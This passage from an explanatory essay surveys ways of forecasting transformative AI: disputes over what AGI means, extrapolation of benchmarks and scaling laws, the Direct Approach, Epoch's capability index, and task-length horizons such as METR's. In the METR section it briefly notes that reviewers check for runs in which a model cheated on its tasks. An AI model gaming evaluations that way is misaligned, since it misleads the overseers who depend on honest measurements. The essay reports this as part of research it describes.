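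Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. But this is a projection, and slow adoption can keep productivity growth low just as missing abilities can. The workplace studies they cite date from 2023, when models were much less capable than they are now.

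They also discount AI's proofs of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they say these proofs mainly reflect fast search and recombination of known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity does not explain why Navier–Stokes stayed open, since mathematicians had worked on it for generations.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

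The two sides make conflicting factual claims about how models behave outside familiar tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call current systems brittle and sensitive to how users phrase a request, whereas Chen and colleagues think models are as flexible as people. Later evidence has favored Chen and colleagues. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human in the test's baseline.

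This is still a benchmark, and the organization behind it warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. But it measures learning in a new setting, which is much of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say benchmarks leave out. The difference between the two scores also partly supports their view by showing how much can depend on the software built around a model. Marcus has separately committed to a standard that a system could meet. He and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

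Other parts of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on every test result. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the process behind an answer matters as well as the answer. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that pigeons reason abstractly. Vannacci (2026), in another letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, goes further and argues that next-word prediction already explains what LLMs do without any need to call them intelligent, and that a claim of AGI would require behavior that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could pass that test, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism.

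The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the point on Daily Nous. In principle, a gigantic look-up table could hold a good answer to every typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So it is reasonable to consider how a system came about when inferring intelligence from its behavior. Maudlin may well be right about intelligence, but his point matters little for forecasting TAI, which is about AI's effects on the world. A table that could answer any question in science or engineering would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

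The term AGI also has commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement, revised in October 2025, under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. An expert panel would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had done so, and would need an agreed definition of AGI, which does not exist.

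### Stricter definitions with near dates

Hassabis sets a much higher standard for AGI than Chen and colleagues. In January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. Kantrowitz records in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that Hassabis replied "absolutely not" and objected to using AGI as a marketing term. In his view, AGI must have *all* the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to propose a new theory of physics or create a new genre of art, as well as solve problems that people set for it.

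Chen and colleagues would put feats like Einstein's and Mozart's in the superhuman tier. Hassabis disagrees because Einstein and Mozart achieved them with ordinary human brains. Chen and colleagues compare a model with one person, while Hassabis compares it with the best that any human brain has done. Both comparisons are valid, but Hassabis's standard is bound to give a later date for AGI.

Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Hassabis and Manyika, where the cutoff is 1910, he says current systems would clearly fail. The test is admirably specific, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from.

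Hassabis has nonetheless shortened his forecast quickly. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, or roughly 2031 to 2036. By October he put it two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Part of the change may come from a narrower definition of AGI. In January Hassabis wanted AGI to include "physical intelligence", such as an athlete's control of the body, and said robotics was still far from it. Kanchwala's report of the October forecast mentions only cognitive abilities.

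Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, divides AGI into stages. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the entire human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Legg called it premature to say that AGI had arrived. In the new institute's launch essay, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon.

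If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after the period Hassabis gives for a similar standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on the definition that Legg wrote with Hutter, so it is awkward for them that Legg gave even odds of a system with ordinary human generality by 2028.

### AGI without a transformed world

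If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI had arrived by February 2026, even though the world had not gone through anything like an industrial revolution. AGI in their sense is therefore not sufficient for TAI. This has precedents. People had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years before they built a steam engine. ENIAC was a general-purpose computer in 1945, but decades passed before computers changed most people's work.

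Chen and colleagues also leave speed, efficiency, profitability and autonomy out of their definition of intelligence, though an economic transformation may need them. When critics object that LLMs need far more data than a child to learn a concept, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. But an employer whose work changes every few months would care a great deal about how long learning takes. Karnofsky's test for TAI counts AI that can do most of the world's paid work unaided and at roughly human cost. An oracle that waits for questions and needs someone to check its answers could meet Chen and colleagues' definition without coming close to passing Karnofsky's test.

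Under a stricter definition of AGI, the gap between AGI and TAI could disappear, or TAI could even come first. A system that could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 might well be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology, which is another of Karnofsky's ways to qualify as TAI. Hassabis also requires great original art, so a system that automated science but made only derivative art could transform the world without being AGI by his standard.

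Forecasters therefore need to use the same definition of AGI for its arrival date and for the lag to TAI. Someone who expects TAI five years after AGI as Hassabis defines it, and who accepts 2029 as the date of AGI, expects TAI in 2034. If they hear that AGI arrived in 2026 by a weaker definition and add the same five years, they get 2031, although nothing about the technology has changed. The lag from the weaker kind of AGI should be eight years.

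It is safer to forecast the arrival of AGI and its spread separately. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader started from a forecast that gave a one-in-four chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The reader combined this with a forecast of how quickly AI would then spread, and calculated a one-in-sixteen chance that it would actually be doing half of those jobs by 2030. This implies a one-in-four chance that AI would spread that fast once it was able to do the work. The one-in-sixteen figure is a minimum, because AI might instead reach that ability in 2028 or 2029 and spread faster.

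## The view that arrival can be read from the improvement of language models

Some forecasters avoid the argument over what counts as AGI by tracking how well language models predict text. The models improve in a regular way as developers use more compute, and since 2020 several people have tried to use this pattern to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. As in Karnofsky's comparison with heating water, they need to find a quantity that rises steadily, like temperature, and to know what level of it corresponds to transformative AI, like the boiling point.

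### Extrapolating benchmark scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) builds on OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3. OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes and tested them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The models were given only a few worked examples before answering.

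Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model predicts), which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models did well for their size as a result, so a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of building bigger models properly. Finnveden then used a published formula to work out how much compute a given loss would take. Plotting against loss assumes that two models that predict text equally well will also do about equally well on the benchmarks, whatever their size and amount of training data.

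Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0 meant guessing and 100 percent meant the best achievable result, which he put about 5 percent above human performance where a human score was available. He expected each category to follow an S-curve, in which a model guesses at first, improves quickly as it picks up useful patterns, and then slows as it nears the maximum. Arithmetic already showed the early part of the curve, since scores did not improve among the smaller models and then rose suddenly. With noisy scores, one can rarely tell where an S-curve will bend until it has bent. He therefore fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and suspected that the S-curves were slightly pessimistic because the trends in most categories still looked straight.

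The forecaster who drew these curves estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020. A multiple of 100,000 to 1 million seemed more likely, and would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thought better algorithms and cheaper hardware could bring this down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. In his view, a model that good could handle customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not most of the economy's work. He expected models to reach near-perfect scores some time before transformative AI arrived.

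*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) tested the trend against a newer Google model with 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. PaLM's average score landed on the curve, although it did better than predicted on a suite of language-understanding tests and worse on factual questions. In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, and its average also landed on the curve, though OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. Algorithms had improved since GPT-3, so both models should have beaten a trend that ignored such improvements. Still, a curve fitted to earlier models had predicted the average score of a model trained with roughly eight times as much compute as any of them. The method succeeded at predicting scores, but hardly anyone would say that the economy changed when models mastered those four tests.

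Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) rates language models by school level instead of benchmark scores. It puts GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100. Forecasters call the combined total *effective compute*. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about 100,000-fold more by the end of 2027, which is somewhat faster than his own yearly rates imply (half an order of magnitude each from compute and algorithms). Together with "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them work as agents, this growth could produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, leading to a model that does an AI researcher's job. He admits that the comparison with people is "highly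 imperfect", and a critique on the site Lawfare calls the high-school baseline a leap of faith. The growth in compute is better supported than the argument's other assumption, that equal multiples of compute produce equal steps up the school ladder. Karnofsky warned forecasters not to count on such "polite" progress.

### From loss to ability: the Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to infer a language model's ability from its loss, without using benchmarks or school grades. They offered their method, the Direct Approach, as an alternative to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which based its compute estimates on biological comparisons such as the size of the human brain.

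Barnett and Besiroglu's premise is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts cannot tell a model's long, original programs from those of human programmers, even by checking whether they run, then the model can program. Turing's imitation game depends on the same idea. They added a way to calculate how close a model is to passing.

They began with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published it in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla:

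L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann's team estimated from many training runs: E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not reliably predict whether a writer would choose "glad" or "happy". The rest, L − E, is the excess loss, which comes from the model's shortcomings. For Chinchilla it was about 0.25 per token.

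Excess loss also measures how easily someone could tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. If people would write the next word with a probability of 2 percent and the model with a probability of 1 percent, that word doubles the odds in favor of a person. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the judge can keep a running total of the evidence. Each token moves the total toward the right answer by an average amount equal to the excess loss. (This is exact for text by a person and a good approximation for text by a model that writes much like one.)

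Suppose the judge stops at 90 percent confidence. That means odds of 9 to 1, or a running total of ln 9 (about 2.2) in one direction or the other. The judge will be right nine times in ten, so the average total at the end, counted toward the right answer, is

0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76

With an excess loss of 0.05 per token, the judge needs about 1.76 / 0.05 = 35 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

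No human reader is that good. The ideal judge knows exactly how probable each word is for both writers, while a person notices only some of the clues. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence a person takes from each token by a "slowdown" factor, *s*. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text, or about 1,760 tokens in this example. They call the result the model's k-performance:

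k = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

A higher k suggests greater competence. If a chess grandmaster needs an average of 250 moves to tell a program's play from a human grandmaster's, the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because few games last that long. The same reasoning applies to progressively longer texts, such as tweets, blog posts and scientific papers. If an expert needs more text than a whole paper contains to tell a model's writing from a human's, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into papers. Barnett and Besiroglu consider cheap, automated science a strong candidate for TAI.

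### How much compute, and by when

For a text ten times as long to pass the same judge, the excess loss has to be ten times smaller. Shrinking both of its terms tenfold achieves this with the least compute. That takes 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many parameters (N) and 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as much data (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it rises by a factor of 870 × 3,700, or about 3 million. Doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute.

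*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) expresses the law in terms of compute alone. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss is about 1,070 / C^0.154, where C is training compute in FLOP. Substituting this into the formula for k gives the compute needed for texts of various lengths to pass at 90 percent confidence.

| Text | Tokens | Compute if the judge's slowdown is 50 | Compute if the judge's slowdown is 10 |
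|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 50 | 1 × 10^18 FLOP | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Short essay | 1,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Scientific paper | 5,600 | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 8 × 10^35 FLOP |
| Book | 100,000 | 3 × 10^39 FLOP | 1 × 10^44 FLOP |

A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs less text to recognize a model's writing than one with a slowdown of 50, so fooling that judge takes more compute. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would fool the first judge for about 130 tokens and the second for about 650.

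The table also implies a gap between human-level writing and TAI. The paper takes about 70,000 times more compute than the essay in both columns, because the judge's slowness changes the compute for both lengths by the same factor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner's yearly rates imply, the gap is about five years. This is far shorter than the 35 years in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and it comes from a formula that anyone can check. But it depends heavily on the assumption that a text as long as one paper is enough.

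Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged knowing little about the two key inputs. They averaged guesses from Epoch staff, which gave a slowdown of 10 to 289 and a required length of 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, with a 15 percent chance that the true value is below each range and a 15 percent chance that it is above. Because the exponent is steep, the range for the slowdown changes the compute required by a factor of about 4 billion, and the range for the length by about 60 billion. If the two inputs are independent, the middle 70 percent of outcomes spans about 14 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Cotra's model for a distribution spanning more than 20, and their own is not obviously much narrower. If compute grows tenfold a year, the range of lengths implies that models would reach the required length three to 14 years after they can write a 1,000-token essay.

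They reply, reasonably, that people can measure the slowdown. They proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it, and comparing their speed with the ideal judge's. One could also test the method by predicting how much compute a program needs to master tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and checking the predictions against history.

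Epoch AI used the compute requirement to estimate when TAI would arrive. It chose the scientific paper as its reference for length because the average paper ran to 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens, in 2014. It then projected spending on training, the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms, drew random values for each many times, and counted TAI as achievable once effective compute exceeded the requirement. TAI arrived by 2030 in 57 percent of the simulations, by 2050 in 85 percent and by 2100 in 91 percent. The median year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084.

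Those dates are for when the capability arrives and don't include time for adoption. Epoch presented them as what past trends imply if they continue, not as its staff's overall judgment. Even with such wide ranges for the inputs, the median was only six years away. Effective compute was growing so fast that needing several more orders of magnitude added only a few years, at least until spending approached the limit of what the world economy could support.

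### Criticisms and replies

The compute figures are upper bounds, because being indistinguishable from an expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. The best Go programs, for example, play better than any human and in ways no human would. There may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating people's writing in every detail, so TAI could arrive with much less compute than the table suggests. Epoch tried to allow for this by moving each simulated requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and keeping only five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. This correction is in the right direction, but Epoch guessed its size.

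Whether the bound holds depends on what the judge can see. If the judge sees only the text, a model can pass without running any experiments, because a paper with invented measurements can look exactly like one with real measurements. A defender of the bound can answer that the judge may have unlimited time and tools to try to replicate the results, so the model would have to do real science to pass. But the judge would then be using much more than the text, and the model's loss on the text would no longer predict how long it will go undetected. The premise is safest for work that is entirely text, such as a proof or a program, because checking the text checks the work.

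Irreducible loss, E, is also sometimes confused with human level. If "human level" meant a loss of exactly E, no finite amount of compute would reach it, because the last two terms of the scaling law keep shrinking but never reach zero. Barnett and Besiroglu avoid this by requiring only a loss close enough to E that the judge runs out of text before it can tell the model's writing from a person's. Their standard also doesn't depend on how well people predict the next word. Liu mentions research from 2022 that appears to show GPT-3 already doing this better than people. A good novelist may be poor at guessing another novelist's next word, so predicting words better than people do doesn't amount to writing as well as they do.

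A harder problem is that nobody knows E precisely. Liu converts various estimates into bits per character and finds that most center on about 0.8, while the figure in the Chinchilla law works out to 0.54. Much of the difference may come from the kind of text used and how the researchers split it into tokens. But for a paper-length text and a slowdown of 50, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.016, which is less than 1 percent of E. A small error in E could therefore be as large as the excess loss that the forecast depends on.

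The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* and recommended publishing it, but he had several complaints. The scaling law has four adjustable constants, plus E and the choice of formula, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit past data. Sempere was unsure whether this had caused overfitting, and thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the law would continue to hold. The slowdown factor irritated him because a judge who knew about it could correct for it. He thought it more likely that people sometimes mistake a sign of a machine for a sign of a person.

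Sempere also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, like an image generator that draws a hand wrong. The judge would then jump from doubt to near certainty, well past 90 percent, whereas the formula assumes that the total stops close to the threshold. Sempere's last objection was to the assumption that language is "ergodic", which roughly means that one long enough sample has the same statistics as the language as a whole. Texts that report new discoveries might violate this assumption. Sempere considered most of the assumptions reasonable approximations and fairly described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which is a much weaker claim than "TAI by 2029".

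Liu used nearly the same equations to reach a very different conclusion. To estimate the slowdown, Liu took data from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 60 to 70 percent of games, after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, so they gained between 0.01 and 0.03 units of evidence per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 would have gained about 0.14, which puts the slowdown between 5 and 14. The median guess at Epoch was 53.

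Liu's estimate is based on observed behavior rather than a staff poll like Epoch's, but it is rough. The game used several bots, and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4. The players could also ask questions, which helps a judge more than reading passively. But they were casual players, and trained experts might judge more accurately.

Assuming a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that GPT-4 could write about 150 words before a judge could tell its text from a human's. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times as long, and a model that could write one to that standard would need about 2 billion times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, training that model would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something more, such as better data or a better architecture.

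That conclusion assumes scaling with the methods of 2023, so it doesn't show that AGI is far away. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, better algorithms alone would make up a factor of 2 billion in about 12 years. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, and it concerns benchmark results instead of loss. But it explains how Liu and Epoch could share a formula and disagree so much, since only Liu held algorithms fixed.

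Data may be a tighter limit than money. Increasing the length tenfold takes 3,700 times as much training text. According to Aschenbrenner, Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, had only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Training on the same text repeatedly helps only for a while. Anyone who expects loss to keep falling along the Chinchilla curve for many more orders of magnitude needs to explain where the text will come from.

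### Training that no longer aims at imitation

The Direct Approach treats ability as a by-product of imitation. That described language models well in early 2023, but it fits today's reasoning models much less well. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, but they then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Correct answers are rewarded whether or not a person would have written them that way. This training can make a model more capable while making its text less human, which in Barnett and Besiroglu's terms means a higher excess loss.

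The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released the language model V3 in late December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 less than a month later. It made R1 by giving V3's underlying text-prediction model further training, mostly reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. The best models without reasoning training were then improving by about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained roughly a year of progress without a new round of large-scale text prediction. Someone forecasting from loss would have had no reason to expect R1 to be better.

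The same pattern appears across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested each on later results. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch doesn't attribute all of this to reinforcement learning, because at around the same time developers also began letting models generate much more text before answering.

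The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This matters to a forecaster who started from the essay, because nobody can automatically check whether an essay is insightful. Progress in writing may therefore have stayed closer to the slower trend while progress in mathematics accelerated.

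The Direct Approach still gives an upper bound on the compute required. Barnett and Besiroglu said that there might be a method that needs less compute than imitation, and reinforcement learning appears to be one. But an upper bound is useful for forecasting only if the true figure is close to it, and there is now less reason to think it is. Loss is also a poor measure of progress once developers improve their models by means other than lowering it.

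### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Without loss as a guide, forecasters are back to benchmarks, which wear out. Strong models all score close to 100 percent on an old test and weak models all score close to zero on a new one, so no single test covers more than a few years. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, published a way to join many tests into one long ruler. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

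score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

These letters have different meanings from those in the scaling law. The function σ is an S-curve, like Finnveden's. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

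The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5 on WinoGrande, so the two look similar. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 would score 50 percent and GPT-4 about 1 percent. The difference in capability is the same in both cases, and its size can't be judged from the scores on either test alone.

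The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the best models' capability rises in a nearly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues projected a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. The gain over GPT-5 would be about three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

They also checked how such a forecast would have done in the past. A line drawn in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Looking back, they found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already sped up progress. Their method for detecting accelerations also gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration.

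Epoch AI now updates the scale regularly as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the new scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, a gain of 12 points in ten months. The straight-line forecast was about 11 points, so it has held up well so far.

An overall score can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's models do better on coding tests and worse on tests involving images than their overall scores predict. The benchmarks also lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Scores for the newest and hardest tests are unreliable, because few models have done well enough to show how difficult those tests are.

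For forecasting TAI, though, the index's main weakness is that nobody knows whether a transformative system would score 170 or 250. The Direct Approach does specify a level of loss at which something important should happen, but loss is no longer a good measure of ability, and the index is a much better one. Ho and colleagues looked for a more concrete equivalent to the index score and found that it closely tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

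## The view that the gap depends on how long tasks take

A student can write a school essay in an hour or two, while a research project takes a scientist months. Some forecasters think that difference explains most of the gap. They argue that AI masters short tasks first, because a long task has more places to go wrong, and that the gap is the time developers need to get from models that can do an hour's work to models that can do a year's. Task length is easier to interpret than an index score, because anyone can see roughly what "one year" would mean. The idea has gone through three versions since 2020.

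### Cotra's effective horizon

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model started from the amount of computation a human brain does and estimated the cost of training a neural network on a similar scale. That cost depends on how soon the network gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model that runs a business might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether an adjustment had made it better or worse. Cotra called this delay, counted in the model's own working time, the *effective horizon length*. In simplified form:

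training compute = compute per second of work × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples

Training with a horizon a thousand times longer therefore takes a thousand times as much computation. Nobody knew what horizon transformative AI would need, so Cotra used three ranges: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to 1 million seconds, and 1 million to 1 billion seconds. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about half a minute, nine hours and a year. She weighted the short range at 20 percent, the medium at 30 percent and the long at 15 percent. She split the remaining 35 percent between other biological comparisons and the chance that all the estimates were too low.

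Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required in about the same time, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Together, these trends double effective compute about 1.3 times a year. Each step up in horizon requires 1,000 times more compute, or about ten doublings, which delays TAI by nearly eight years while spending keeps growing. The short and long cases are therefore about 15 years apart. Her overall median was around 2050.

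Later reviewers traced much of the error in that date to its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra had only one study of this to work from, on image recognition, and she rounded its result down. Ho and colleagues' more recent estimate is that the compute required falls sixfold each year, which means it halves every five months. With that figure in the same calculation, a thousandfold increase in training cost adds about three years instead of eight. Even a much slower rate would considerably narrow the spread between Cotra's cases.

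The other doubt is whether models need much training on long tasks. In the comments on Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, put the training requirement at about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He understood Cotra to put it at about 10^36, ten million times higher, because she expected models to need a lot of practice on long tasks. Kokotajlo expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. He seems to have been closer to right. Today's models learned mainly by predicting the next word, about the shortest task possible, and then by solving problems that a computer could grade quickly, yet they can finish some tasks that take people days. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040.

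### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo dropped the link to training cost and used task length to describe what a finished system can do, which makes AGI a matter of degree. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only time *t* per task.

| Time *t* | Examples of what a t-AGI would do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognize objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
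| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, do most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| 1 day | Write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, make new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He stops at a year because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts that don't require anyone to understand the whole. In 2023 he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. When asked how fast *t* would grow, he guessed tenfold every year and a half, but called the figure very rough. That is a doubling every 5.4 months, and later measurements suggest it was a good guess.

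Ngo expects task length to matter mainly because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. A language model's situation also drifts further from anything in its training data the longer it works.

A commenter who had helped design a new type of lidar, a laser-based sensor, replied that the kind of work a task involves matters more than how long it takes. Summarizing a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and the commenter expected AI to do it soon. Working out the principles of an unfamiliar device also takes a month, but the engineer has to build concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, and the commenter thought language models would never manage that. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at the same time. He still expected those advances to come closer together than people who ignored task length would think, and he added that an expert's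 month-long summary of a book would involve new concepts too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ngo's definition covers "most cognitive tasks", which nobody has tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, narrowed the question to one it could measure. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They chose length because AI agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single action, according to METR's 2025 blog post of the same title.

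METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a slow worker pulls it up less than an ordinary average.) Each model tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve to the results:

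P(success) = σ(w × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *H* is the model's 50 percent horizon, *w* is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues used. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80 percent.

These two lengths can be far apart. On LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points imply that GPT-5 would succeed about 36 percent of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50 percent horizon and 13 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long. If its risk of failure had been the same in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would have been 44 minutes. The actual figure of 25 minutes suggests that tasks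 of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. When models finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

### The January 2026 revision and the latest values

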